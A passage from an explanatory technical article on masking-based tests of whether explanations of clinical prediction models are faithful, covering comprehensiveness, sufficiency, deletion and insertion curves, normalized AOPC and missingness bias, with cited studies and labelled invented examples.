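# Testing explanations of clinical prediction models by masking evidence: methods, findings and limits

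## What a masking test asks of an explanation

A masking test checks an explanation of a prediction made by a computer model, such as a clinical prediction model. The explanation identifies part of the input, for example a patch of an X-ray, as the part the prediction depends on. The tester hides that part, or hides everything else, runs the model again and compares the predictions. If the part matters as much as the explanation implies, the prediction should change when that part is hidden and stay roughly the same when only that part is left.

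### Clinical prediction models and their explanations

A clinical prediction model takes information about one patient and returns a probability. The *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024), a reporting guideline, divides these models into diagnostic ones, which estimate the probability that a condition is present, and prognostic ones, which estimate the probability of a future outcome. The input may be a few measurements, as in the Framingham score for cardiovascular disease, or a scan, a day of vital signs or a discharge note. When the model is a short regression equation, a doctor can read off what each measurement contributes, which isn't possible with a neural network that has millions of parameters. The statement also notes that with machine learning, it can be unclear even which predictors a model uses.

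Developers usually report how well a model ranks patients, and the standard measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the chance that the model gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen patient with the condition than to a randomly chosen patient without it. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, evaluate a model for ovarian tumors that scores 0.91 on 894 women. They show how little the AUROC measures. Dividing all of the model's probabilities by 100 would leave the AUROC at 0.91, but a surgeon who followed the new numbers would treat a woman with near-certain cancer as low risk. The AUROC also doesn't show which parts of the input produced the ranking, so developers add an explanation for that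 purpose.

The explanation for a scan is usually a heatmap, a colored overlay that is brightest where the image supposedly mattered most. For tables of measurements it tends to be a ranked list of features, and for notes a few selected passages. Written explanations are the newest form. *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis* (Kamalov, 2026) studies systems in which a language model turns a table of feature scores into a paragraph for the clinician.

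Most of these forms start from an attribution, a score for each evidence unit that is meant to express how much the unit contributed to one prediction. (An evidence unit is the smallest piece of input that a test hides or keeps: an image patch, an hour of vital signs, a passage of a note.) The common methods get their scores in quite different ways:

- Gradient methods calculate how much the output would change if each pixel or word changed slightly. Grad-CAM, a popular variant for images, uses gradients to weight the network's internal activations at each location.
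- LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*, runs the model on many altered copies of one input and fits a simple model to the outputs. The simple model's coefficients serve as the scores.
- SHAP, from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, splits one prediction into contributions from each feature, which add up to the difference between that prediction and a reference value.
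- Attention weights are numbers that some networks compute anyway, as they combine the words of a text, and developers can simply read them off as scores.

All four produce a clear explanation whether or not it is correct. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) reports that attention weights do not in general give faithful explanations, probably because the network has already mixed information from different words before it weights them. Kamalov's study of SHAP-style scores hid the results of costly tests, such as amyloid scans, for 307 people with mild cognitive impairment and had the dementia model fill the gaps in one of five standard ways. Between 12% and 23% of the total attribution went to tests whose results the model did not have, because the filler value is still an input and receives attribution like any other.

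### Four claims that come apart

Suppose a hospital group trains a pneumonia model on chest X-rays from two sites. Site A is a referral hospital where a third of the films show pneumonia, and at site B hardly any do. Technicians at site A place a small metal marker in the corner of each film. For a new film from site A, the model returns a probability of 0.86, and the heatmap highlights a hazy patch in the right lung. The radiologist sees the haze too, and later tests confirm pneumonia.

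So far there is nothing to complain about. But the model's output depends almost entirely on the marker. Cover the hazy patch and the probability slips to 0.84. Cover the marker instead and it drops to 0.30. (The case and its numbers are invented.)

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, supply the two terms that matter most here. An explanation is plausible to the degree that it convinces people, and faithful to the degree that it accurately reflects how the model reached its prediction. The heatmap on the lung is highly plausible and not at all faithful. Two further claims are easy to run together with these. One is that the evidence is medically valid, meaning that the highlighted finding really does bear on the disease, as haze in the lung bears on pneumonia. The other is that the prediction is correct. Small changes to the story separate all four:

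| Version of the case | Faithful? | Plausible? | Evidence medically valid? | Prediction correct? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Heatmap on the haze; output depends on the marker | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Heatmap on the marker; output depends on the marker | yes | no | no | yes |
| Heatmap on the haze; output depends on the haze, which is fluid from heart failure | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Heatmap on a skin fold that a hurried reader takes for haze; output depends on the fold | yes | yes | no | no |

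In the second row, the heatmap on a metal marker is a good explanation of a bad model, and a hospital would very much want to see it, but people tend to mistake it for a broken explanation. The first row is more dangerous. Jacovi and Goldberg make the same point with a judge who sees a reoffending prediction together with a convincing but unfaithful explanation, which they suggest may be the worst case. *Guidelines and Evaluation of Clinical Explainable AI in Medical Image Analysis* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes the harm for doctors, who judge whether to trust a prediction by how reasonable its explanation looks. If the explanation is unfaithful, a doctor may reject a correct prediction because the map looks unreasonable. If developers choose a method because its maps look sensible, the maps may reassure a doctor about a wrong prediction. The paper therefore requires faithfulness,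 which it calls truthfulness, before anyone considers plausibility.

The marker is realistic. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) used chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital, where 34.2% showed pneumonia, and from the National Institutes of Health, where 1.2% did. Sorting the pooled X-rays by hospital alone gave an AUROC of 0.861 for pneumonia. A network trained on both sites reached 0.931 on the pooled X-rays, but 0.805 and 0.733 within the two sites and 0.815 on X-rays from a third hospital system in Indiana. Another network, trained to recognize the hospital, was right on more than 99.9% of X-rays from the first two sites, and the metal tokens that technicians put in the corner were among its strongest cues.

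That evidence makes a strong case that the pneumonia network used information about which hospital a film came from, though it doesn't prove that the network used the tokens. When Zech and colleagues resampled the training films so that 9.9% of Mount Sinai's and 0.1% of the Institutes' showed pneumonia, the AUROC on films from those two sites was 0.899, compared with 0.739 when both sites had the same rate. On the Indiana films, the AUROC was lower with the unbalanced training set (0.641) than with the balanced one (0.732).

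### Hiding the evidence, or hiding everything else

A masking test addresses only the first column of the table. In one run, the tester masks only the selected evidence, and the model's confidence should fall if the prediction depends on it. In the other run, the tester masks everything else, and the probability should stay close to its original value if the selected evidence is enough to support the prediction. The lung heatmap for the invented film fails the first run because covering the haze barely changes the prediction. It would presumably fail the second as well, because masking everything outside the hazy patch would hide the marker.

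A masking test can hide the evidence an explanation highlights, to see whether the prediction depends on it, or show the model only that evidence, to see whether it is enough. Researchers score these two runs as comprehensiveness and sufficiency. An accurate explanation can do well on one and badly on the other. If both lungs are hazy on a chest X-ray and the heatmap covers only the right one, hiding the right lung may change the prediction little because the left still supports it, while the right lung alone may be enough to produce it. Choosing what to put in place of the hidden pixels is harder than it sounds. Covering any part of the image may also disrupt the model, so testers usually compare a drop in its output with a random control, which is the same test on randomly chosen evidence of the same size.

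The technique grew out of image classification. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, slid a grey square across photographs and recorded the classifier's output at each position to find out whether the network located the object or relied on its surroundings. On a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, covering the dog's face changed the top label to "tennis ball". Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, used the idea to grade an explanation rather than to probe a model. Their method scored every pixel of a handwritten digit, and they then inverted the pixels in order of score. The prediction for the true digit fell quickly when they started with the highest scores and slowly when they inverted pixels with scores near zero.

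Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, applied the test to photographs. They replaced small squares with random pixel values, most relevant first, until about 16% of the image had been replaced, and compared the fall in the classifier's score with the fall when squares were replaced in random order. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, introduced the names most people now use for image tests, deletion and insertion. Deletion removes pixels in order of importance and tracks how fast the probability falls, while insertion adds them back in the same order and tracks how fast it rises.

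DeYoung and colleagues built the ERASER text benchmark from seven datasets in which people had marked the passages that support each answer (one dataset consists of articles about randomized medical trials). They measured how well the passages a model selected agreed with the human markings, and separately measured how the prediction changed when they removed the selected passages or kept only those passages. Clinical researchers have since adopted the method. For example, *Explainable artificial intelligence in deep learning–based detection of aortic elongation* applies pixel flipping to Grad-CAM and LIME heatmaps on 70 chest X-rays.

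### Why intervene instead of looking

A radiologist who finds a heatmap sensible has judged its plausibility, not its faithfulness to how the model works. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that faithfulness tests should not involve human judgment, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. They also reject answer keys drawn up by people, because these show how a person would reach the right answer, while a faithful explanation of a model's mistake has to show how the model made it.

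Petsiuk and colleagues give the standard example: a classifier may detect cows by the grass around them, and an accurate heatmap would then be marked down for not highlighting the cow. The digits in Bach and colleagues' experiment show the same thing more clearly. Many of the high-scoring pixels for a "3" were off the pen stroke, in the blank space on the left. Inverting them turns the digit into an "8", so the blank space was evidence for a "3", even though its high scores look like an error.

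A masking test can also reveal a difference that inspection misses. Samek and colleagues computed gradient heatmaps for one scene classifier on two collections of photographs, and the maps looked close to random on both. Under masking, the maps clearly beat random order on images from the collection that had supplied the classifier's training data, at least for the first squares removed, but they did worse than random order on the other collection.

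Measuring whether doctors decide better with an explanation than without it is worthwhile, and arguably what counts in a clinic, but it doesn't show whether the explanation is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the nicer-looking explanations, and their decisions would improve, even though the highlighted words played no part in any prediction.

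### One model, one case

The result of a masking test applies only to the model and input tested. Covering the haze on one film shows how one network's output for that film changes. It is not evidence of what causes pneumonia or how the network would respond after retraining. Testers usually average over many patients, which can support a claim such as "this heatmap method is mostly faithful for this model on films like these", but it remains uncertain whether the next patient's heatmap is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg favour this kind of claim. They argue that every explanation simplifies, so a critic can always find an input on which it fails. They would therefore rather assess degrees of faithfulness for particular models, tasks and kinds of input than give a yes-or-no verdict.

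A failed test also gives limited information. On the invented film, it shows that the model hardly needed the haze, but the tester still has to find the marker by covering other things. Real films are harder to test because other cues may also reveal the hospital. The hospital-recognition network that Zech and colleagues trained could identify a film from the National Institutes of Health with at least 95% certainty from any one of about 36 of the image's 49 regions, on average. Someone who suspected the marker on such a film could cover it, see almost no change and wrongly conclude that the network didn't use it, since the rest of the image still reveals the hospital. Duplicate cues like these violate an assumption that Jacovi and Goldberg identify behind heatmap explanations and the erasure tests applied to them, that each part of the input contributes independently of the others. They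 report that the field relies on this assumption, but decline to endorse it.

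## Measuring reliance: sufficiency, comprehensiveness and masking curves

Duplicate cues are easiest to study in a model small enough to test completely. One invented model, for example, estimates the probability that an intensive-care patient will go into shock within 12 hours. It has three evidence units: the latest lactate result (L), the blood pressure (H, for hypotension) and a nurse's note (N) that also mentions the high lactate. Three units can be shown or hidden in only eight combinations, so a tester can run the model on all of them.

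| Units | Prediction from these units alone | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| L, H, N | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0 |
| L, H | 0.88 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| L, N | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| H, N | 0.86 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| L | 0.80 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| N | 0.80 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| H | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.50 |
| none | 0.10 | 0 | 0.80 |

### Two scores for a selection

The last two columns hold the scores that DeYoung and colleagues defined for the ERASER benchmark. Let S be the set of units an explanation selects, and p(S) the probability the model returns when it sees only those units. Then:

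comprehensiveness(S) = p(all units) − p(all units except S)

sufficiency gap(S) = p(all units) − p(S)

If the explanation selects lactate, hiding lactate lowers the prediction from 0.90 to 0.86, so comprehensiveness is 0.04. Showing only lactate gives 0.80, so the gap is 0.10. For blood pressure, comprehensiveness is 0.02 and the gap is 0.50. For lactate and the note together, comprehensiveness is 0.50 and the gap is 0.02. An explanation is better when its comprehensiveness is higher and its gap is lower. DeYoung and colleagues call the gap "sufficiency", so lower sufficiency is better in their tables and in most papers since. When a model chooses among several classes, p stays the probability of the class it predicted from the full input, even if the masked input would get a different label.

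Either score can be negative. A negative sufficiency gap means that the model is more confident with the selected evidence alone than with the full input, for instance because the rest of the input contains evidence against the prediction.

The comprehensiveness of a set always equals the sufficiency gap of the units outside it. Lactate's comprehensiveness of 0.04, for example, is also the sufficiency gap for blood pressure and the note together. Testing whether the prediction depends on lactate therefore amounts to testing whether the other two units are enough to reproduce it.

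An explanation that selects the whole input gets perfect scores, here 0.80 for comprehensiveness and 0 for sufficiency, but is useless. Scores are therefore meaningful only at a stated evidence budget k, the number of units an explanation may contain. DeYoung and colleagues set k for each dataset to the average length of the passages that people had marked.

Sufficiency and comprehensiveness scores also depend on the scale used for the probability. *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025) computes both on the logarithm of the probability. A fall from 0.90 to 0.40 is 0.50 on the ordinary scale and 0.81 on the logarithmic scale, which gives much more weight to falls toward zero probability.

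### Backups and partners

Lactate and blood pressure have similarly low comprehensiveness scores (0.04 and 0.02), but the model predicts 0.80 from lactate alone and 0.40 from blood pressure alone. Comprehensiveness doesn't reflect this difference because the note repeats the lactate result, so the model can still use that result when either lactate or the note is hidden. Hiding both lowers the prediction by 0.50, about eight times the sum of the drops from hiding each separately.

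This is redundancy, where two or more units carry the same evidence, so removing any one of them changes the prediction little. The sufficiency gap handles redundancy better, at 0.10 for lactate and 0.50 for blood pressure, but it does not distinguish lactate with blood pressure from lactate with the note, since both pairs have a gap of 0.02. Only comprehensiveness, at 0.10 for the first pair and 0.50 for the second, shows that an explanation naming lactate and blood pressure has left out the note, which could have supported nearly the same prediction.

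Joint dependence is the opposite case: units matter only in combination. Suppose another invented model predicts a dangerous rise in potassium. Its inputs are the patient's creatinine (C, a measure of kidney function), drug list (D) and age (A), and it has learned that a certain drug is dangerous only when the kidneys are failing. It returns 0.90 whenever it is given both C and D, and 0.10 otherwise, regardless of age.

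Creatinine now has a comprehensiveness of 0.80 and a sufficiency gap of 0.80. Age has the same gap, so creatinine looks just as useless by that measure alone. But hiding creatinine changes the prediction as much as hiding both creatinine and the drug list, so comprehensiveness alone would suggest that creatinine is the whole explanation. Only the pair does well on both scores, with a comprehensiveness of 0.80 and a sufficiency gap of 0.

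Sufficiency and comprehensiveness together therefore give a rough indication of how a unit relates to the other evidence. If the unit alone nearly reproduces the full prediction but hiding it changes little, other evidence probably supports the same prediction. If hiding it changes the prediction a lot but the unit has no effect alone, the model probably uses it in combination with other evidence. Neither pattern means that the explanation is wrong, though a tester who reports only one score could easily conclude that it is.

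### The random control

Suppose an explanation of the shock prediction has a budget of two units and selects lactate and blood pressure. Hiding both lowers the prediction by 0.10, which is worse than chance, because hiding one of the three possible pairs at random lowers it by 0.233 on average. Hiding lactate alone lowers the prediction by only 0.04, but that is more than the average of 0.027 for a single random unit. An auditor who compared only the raw drops might well mistakenly take the two-unit explanation to be the better one.

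A raw drop depends on how much of the input the tester hid, how easily the model loses confidence, how badly the mask disturbs it, and whether the explanation picked the right units. The random control helps isolate the effect of the explanation's choice of units, as long as the tester uses the same mask and averages over enough random draws. It does the same for the sufficiency gap, which in the shock model averages 0.233 for a random single unit and 0.027 for a random pair.

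DeYoung and colleagues report such a control, averaged over ten runs, for explanations that score every word. The scores below are averages over several budgets:

| Dataset | Words chosen by | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claims checked against source texts (FEVER) | LIME | 0.212 | 0.014 |
| | attention | 0.037 | 0.122 |
| | random | 0.034 | 0.122 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another (e-SNLI) | LIME | 0.437 | 0.389 |
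| | attention | 0.105 | 0.583 |
| | random | 0.081 | 0.487 |
| Articles on medical trials (Evidence Inference) | LIME | 0.006 | −0.128 |
| | attention | −0.002 | −0.023 |
| | random | −0.001 | −0.026 |

Attention's comprehensiveness score is nearly three times as high on e-SNLI as on FEVER, but most of that difference also appears in the random rows. Its sufficiency gap on e-SNLI is worse than chance. LIME is clearly better than random on both datasets. Without the random control, we couldn't tell whether its gap of 0.389 on e-SNLI was good or bad.

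On the medical articles, the attention scores agreed far better than chance with the passages human annotators had marked (0.506 against 0.014 for random scores, on a scale where 1 is perfect), yet hiding the high-scoring words changed nothing. The scores therefore seem to be a plausible but unfaithful explanation. This evidence is weaker than it seems, though, because the model did poorly on the task, with an F1 score of 0.429 out of 1, and a model that has learned little may not rely much on any of the words.

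A small margin over the random-order control can also mean that evidence is spread throughout the input. Samek and colleagues found much smaller differences between heatmap order and random order on photographs of scenes than on photographs of objects, which they attribute to cluttered scenes containing evidence almost everywhere. Masking a random square in a picture of a kitchen is likely to remove some evidence that it is a kitchen. Similarly, if half the notes from a long admission mention sepsis, masking notes at random will probably remove some of the evidence for it.

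The margin between the attribution-ordered and random-ordered curves varies from case to case, so a tester should also check that it isn't noise. *How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?* (2026) computes this margin for each of 30 randomly sampled sales series, then uses a t-test to check whether the average differs from zero. A clinical test could do the same with patients in place of sales series.

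Explanations of the same size are harder to define when a metric uses continuous scores instead of a fixed selection, because one explanation method may then lose more information than another. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) corrects for the expected loss.

### Curves instead of a single budget

Any one budget is a little arbitrary, so a masking curve instead records the model's output as units are masked or restored one at a time, from the top-ranked to the bottom. If an attribution ranks the three units of the shock model L, N, H, the deletion curve starts at 0.90 and falls to 0.86, 0.40 and 0.10 as the tester masks them in that order. The insertion curve starts at 0.10, with everything masked, and rises to 0.80, 0.88 and 0.90 as the tester restores them in the same order.

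Testers reduce each curve to an area, which in practice is an average. Yoshikawa and Iwata (2024), in *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers*, write out the formulas. For an input with N units:

deletion score = (1/N) × the sum, for i = 1 to N, of p(all units except the top i)

insertion score = (1/N) × the sum, for i = 1 to N, of p(the top i units)

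Both lie between 0 and 1, and a good explanation has a low deletion score and a high insertion score.

The area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC, is the average drop along the deletion curve:

AOPC = (1/N) × the sum, for i = 1 to N, of [p(all units) − p(all units except the top i)]

For the order L, N, H the drops are 0.04, 0.50 and 0.80, and their average is 0.447. For H, N, L they are 0.02, 0.10 and 0.80, which gives 0.307. With the same mask and the same steps, AOPC is just the original prediction minus the deletion score. All six possible orders look like this:

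| Order, most relevant first | Prediction after each masking step | AOPC | Deletion score | Insertion score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| L, N, H | 0.86, 0.40, 0.10 | 0.447 | 0.453 | 0.860 |
| N, L, H | 0.88, 0.40, 0.10 | 0.440 | 0.460 | 0.860 |
| L, H, N | 0.86, 0.80, 0.10 | 0.313 | 0.587 | 0.860 |
| N, H, L | 0.88, 0.80, 0.10 | 0.307 | 0.593 | 0.853 |
| H, L, N | 0.88, 0.80, 0.10 | 0.307 | 0.593 | 0.727 |
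| H, N, L | 0.88, 0.80, 0.10 | 0.307 | 0.593 | 0.720 |

An order scores well on deletion if it removes both lactate and its backup at the start, so L, H, N scores badly even though it puts lactate first. Insertion scores depend little on where the backup comes, because one copy of the lactate result is enough to restore most of the prediction. Only the orders that start with blood pressure score worse on insertion.

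As a result, methods that score each unit by masking it alone would give lactate 0.04 and the other two units 0.02 each. Lactate would come first, but the order of the other two would be arbitrary, and the AOPC would be 0.447 or 0.313 depending on that order.

On images, the two tests can favor different methods for a related reason. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) argues that deletion favors heatmaps that pick out the important regions sharply, while insertion favors more spread-out maps, which bring in secondary evidence early. In its comparison, RISE did best on insertion and the paper's own method did best on deletion. The paper prefers deletion because deletion's early steps stay close to the original image, whereas insertion starts from a black one.

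Deletion masks the most relevant units first. A tester can also mask the least relevant first, in which case a good explanation keeps the curve flat for as long as possible. For the ranking L, N, H, this means masking blood pressure, then the note, then lactate, and the prediction falls from 0.90 to 0.88, 0.80 and 0.10. These are the values of the insertion curve in reverse order. The values match only if both tests use the same mask, and Petsiuk and colleagues deliberately use different ones, flat color for deletion and blur for insertion.

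Subtracting one AOPC from the other gives the area between the two curves, 0.447 − 0.307 = 0.140. A random ranking should score about zero on this measure, because its reverse is also a random ranking. Hsieh, Fang and Wei (2026), in *AIM*, therefore treat a large score for random rankings as a sign that the mask is distorting the result. *DocXEval* (2026), a test suite for models that read documents, computes AOPC in descending, ascending and random order.

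AOPC values from different papers are rarely comparable because papers calculate them differently. Samek and colleagues count the starting point, where the drop is zero, as an extra step, which would lower the AOPC of the three-step curve for L, N, H from 0.447 to 0.335. Using the logarithmic scale would instead raise it to 1.02. Papers also stop masking at different points. DeYoung and colleagues mask the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words, while Yoshikawa and Iwata cite image studies that stop after 3.6%, 30% or 50% of the pixels.

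### Why a score doesn't carry over to another model

Comparing AOPC between models is a mistake, even with identical settings. In the shock model, every order of the three units scores between 0.307 and 0.447. In the potassium model, any order that starts with creatinine or the drug list scores 0.80, and the worst orders, which start with age, score 0.533. So the worst possible explanation of the potassium prediction scores higher than the best possible explanation of the shock prediction, although both models output 0.90 with all the evidence and 0.10 with none, and differ only in how they combine the evidence.

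Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, identified this problem and found eleven studies at leading machine-learning venues that had compared AOPC across models. They show that it arises even without redundancy or joint dependence. For example, one model might add up four inputs with weights 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4, and another with weights 0, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2. When all four inputs are 1, the weights are the exact contributions, so an explanation that reports them is perfectly faithful. Its AOPC is 0.75 for the first model and 0.90 for the second, because the second relies mostly on one input.

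In their examples with interactions, a model that needs at least one input from each of two pairs can only reach scores between 0.325 and 0.6. If it needs both inputs from a pair, the range is 0.65 to 0.925.

Their remedy is to report where a score falls within the range available for that model and input:

normalized AOPC = (AOPC − lowest possible AOPC) / (highest possible AOPC − lowest possible AOPC)

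The order L, N, H then scores 1 on the shock model and H, N, L scores 0. A random order scores one third on average. Dividing by the total drop from a full input to a fully masked one, as Hsieh and colleagues do with accuracy, doesn't solve this problem, because both invented models have a total drop of 0.80 and their ranges would still not overlap.

The limits are hard to find because even twelve units can be ordered in 479 million ways. Edin and colleagues tried every order for short texts. For longer ones they used a beam search, which builds an order one unit at a time and keeps only the few most promising partial orders at each step. With the language model BERT, this took roughly a minute on a single high-end processor for a text of about 100 units, and about ten minutes for one of 512. The computation grows with the square of the length, so a full hospital record would need far more.

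They tested twelve public language models and eight attribution methods on five text datasets, none of them clinical. On short Yelp reviews, the highest achievable AOPC averaged around 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another, so a score of 0.25 would be close to the best possible for the first model but poor for the second.

They then ranked the models, and separately the attribution methods, with and without normalization. Kendall's coefficient measures how well two rankings agree. It is 1 when they agree on the order of every pair and 0 when they disagree on as many pairs as they agree on.

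| Dataset | Models, comprehensiveness | Models, sufficiency | Methods, comprehensiveness | Methods, sufficiency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yelp | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| SST-2 | 0.89 | 0.43 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| IMDB | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| SNLI | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| AG-News | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.83 |

Sufficiency here is the AOPC with the least relevant words masked first, so lower is better. In nine of the ten comparisons, normalization changed the ranking of models more than the ranking of methods. The exception is sufficiency on SNLI, where the model ranking didn't change. The size of the effect varies widely, and with only twelve models spread over the datasets, a few swapped pairs can shift a coefficient considerably. Still, a coefficient of 0.25 means that ranking the models by how faithful their explanations are gives largely different results with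 raw and normalized scores.

The method rankings are stable partly because normalization rescales all scores for a given model and input by the same formula, which cannot change their order. Rankings can change only when scores are averaged across inputs, because each input has its own range and normalizing by it changes that input's weight in the average. Edin and colleagues therefore recommend normalizing unless the aim is to rank methods on a single model, and they caution that they haven't tested enough models and tasks to rule out exceptions even then.

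Normalization doesn't remove every difference between models. On the longer Yelp reviews, the best attribution method reached a normalized comprehensiveness of 0.75 on one model and 0.44 on another. Edin and colleagues suspect that the second model violates some of the methods' assumptions, such as that features are independent, but haven't shown this.

When the range is narrow, the normalized score magnifies small differences. In the shock model the range is only 0.14 wide, so the order L, H, N scores 0.05 for putting blood pressure ahead of the note. If the potassium model had only creatinine and the drug list as inputs, both orders would score 0.80, and the formula would divide zero by zero. It seems sensible to report the limits alongside the normalized score.

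### When the measures disagree

Researchers noticed early on that these measures don't always agree with one another, and that even a single measure can give inconsistent results. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (2019) tested whether AOPC ranks heatmap methods the same way from one image to the next, using Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement between raters, with each image treated as a rater. The highest value was 0.48, and researchers often consider values below 0.65 unreliable. An average over many images may still favor one method, but it is a poor guide to which heatmap to trust for the next image.

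Chan, Kong and Liang (2022), in *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, used four attribution methods to explain why a network gave a positive label to the movie review text "A cop story that understands the medium amazingly well". LIME's explanation ranked worst of the four by the sufficiency gap but best by another common measure, the fraction of words a tester must remove, most important first, before the predicted label changes. The reverse was true of a method that scores words by removing them one at a time.

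One study tested which measures to trust by comparing six of them on pairs of explanations, one from a real attribution method and one with random scores. It used 8,000 pairs for each combination of three datasets and two models, and counted how often each measure ranked the real explanation higher. For BERT, comprehensiveness did so in 76.7% of cases and the sufficiency gap in 73.6%. For a smaller network, the figures were 75.5% and 75.1%. Checking only whether removing the top word changes the label ranked the real explanation higher in 8.1% of cases for BERT and 10.5% for the smaller network, mostly because removing one word rarely changes the label, which leaves the two explanations tied.

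Chan and colleagues conclude that testers should use comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which also need only about five runs of the model per explanation. Their comparison assumes that real methods nearly always produce more faithful explanations than random scores do. But the gradient maps that Samek and colleagues tested did worse than random order on one collection of photographs, and a measure that correctly detected such a failure would score lower in this comparison. The comparison is also partly circular, because one of the real methods scores each word by how much the prediction falls when that word is removed, which is comprehensiveness with only one word removed. The study is good evidence against the label-change measures but weaker evidence for comprehensiveness and sufficiency.

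More recent work questions whether there is a single winner to find. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that comprehensiveness, the sufficiency gap and a measure called infidelity can contradict each other in pairs on the same prediction. Infidelity treats the attribution as a forecast of how the output will change:

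infidelity = the average of (predicted change − observed change)² over many small changes to the input

The proof uses a model with four features and a budget of two. One attribution exactly predicts the effect of removing each single feature, so its infidelity is zero, but the two features it ranks highest have the worst comprehensiveness (0.70) and the worst gap (0.95) of the three explanations compared. A second explanation has the best gap (0.65), and a third has the best comprehensiveness (0.95). A different explanation is best on each measure because of how the model combines its features, not because of measurement error.

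Shanklin and colleagues argue that faithfulness is an incomplete requirement. A faithful explanation must be accurate about the model, but a list of highlighted features can be read in more than one way. In the shock model, a heatmap or highlighted lab value could mean that lactate is enough for a high prediction, which is true, or that the high prediction depends on lactate, which is false because the note would produce nearly as high a prediction without it. On this view, the tester has to decide how readers will interpret the explanation and then choose the measure that tests that interpretation.

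They illustrate the choice with the notices that American lenders must send when refusing credit. Suppose a short credit history and high card use raise an applicant's risk score by 4 points, but only in combination, while past late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. A SHAP-style method splits the joint effect into 2 and 2, so a notice with room for two reasons lists the late payments and the inquiries. Yet correcting an error in the card-use figure alone would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either listed reason. Whether the notice is misleading depends on whether it is meant to divide up responsibility or to help applicants find mistakes. A doctor checking a risk score for a mistyped lab value has much the same need as an applicant looking for mistakes.

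This argument explains disagreements about what to hide and how to score the result. Shanklin and colleagues leave open how to classify the choice of replacement for the hidden units. That choice matters just as much in practice. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) shows that the ranking of attribution methods under deletion and insertion is highly sensitive to it.

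## What it means to remove evidence from an input

Most models cannot accept an input with a piece missing. An image network needs a value for every pixel, so a tester who hides part of a scan has to put something else there, and the model processes the replacement like any other input. Getting from the result to a claim about the model takes three steps:

1. The masked input represents the same patient without the selected evidence.
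2. The model responds to it as it responds to real inputs.
3. The change in output therefore measures how much the prediction relied on that evidence.

Any of these can be false, and the score looks just as precise when they are.

### When the blank is a finding

The simplest way to remove evidence is to replace it with black, or zero, but in some medical data that looks like disease. Geiger, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods*, give the example of esophageal manometry, which records pressure along the gullet. Low values in a recording can mean that the normal pressure pattern is absent, which is a sign of disease. Zeroing part of a healthy recording therefore adds a sign of disease, while zeroing the diseased part of an abnormal one changes very little, so a faithful explanation could fail the test. Masking a chest X-ray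 can cause a similar problem, because a collapsed lung can appear as a missing lung boundary. In patient records, the absence of a measurement can itself be informative.

Geiger and colleagues propose a stricter standard called semantic missingness. The replacement image should give the classifier almost no evidence for the disease, look like a real medical image, and stay close to the original. They developed this standard for Integrated Gradients, an attribution method that adds up gradients along a path from the replacement image to the original, but masked inputs should meet it too.

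A replacement can also leave the evidence in. Blurring an opacity, for example, softens it but doesn't remove it. *Back to the Baseline* describes a classifier that recognizes huskies by the snow behind them. A faithful heatmap highlights the snow, but when the tester uses a generative model to fill in the highlighted area, it paints more snow. The prediction doesn't change, so the heatmap fails the test even though it is correct. In the invented pneumonia case, a generator trained on films from site A might well paint the metal marker back in, since it would have learned that films have one.

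### Missingness bias

Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, show a brain MRI that a vision transformer (a network that processes an image as a set of patches) correctly labels "tumor". When they black out irrelevant patches, the label changes to "healthy", although the tumor is still visible. Across the dataset, masking shifts predictions toward "healthy" even when the central patches, where a tumor is most likely to be, stay visible. This systematic shift caused by the masking itself is called missingness bias.

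Suppose a heatmap marks exactly the tumor on that scan. In the sufficiency test, the tester blacks out everything else and the model returns "healthy", so a correct explanation scores very badly. In the comprehensiveness test, hiding almost any patch lowers the predicted probability of a tumor, so a poor heatmap gets some credit. If the model already labels a scan "healthy", masking only strengthens that prediction, so nearly any selection looks sufficient.

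The random control removes some of this distortion but probably not all of it. A black patch changes nothing where the background is already black, so random patches that land partly on the background disrupt the scan less than patches placed by a heatmap that stays on the brain.

The usual measure compares how often the model predicts each class on masked and on clean inputs:

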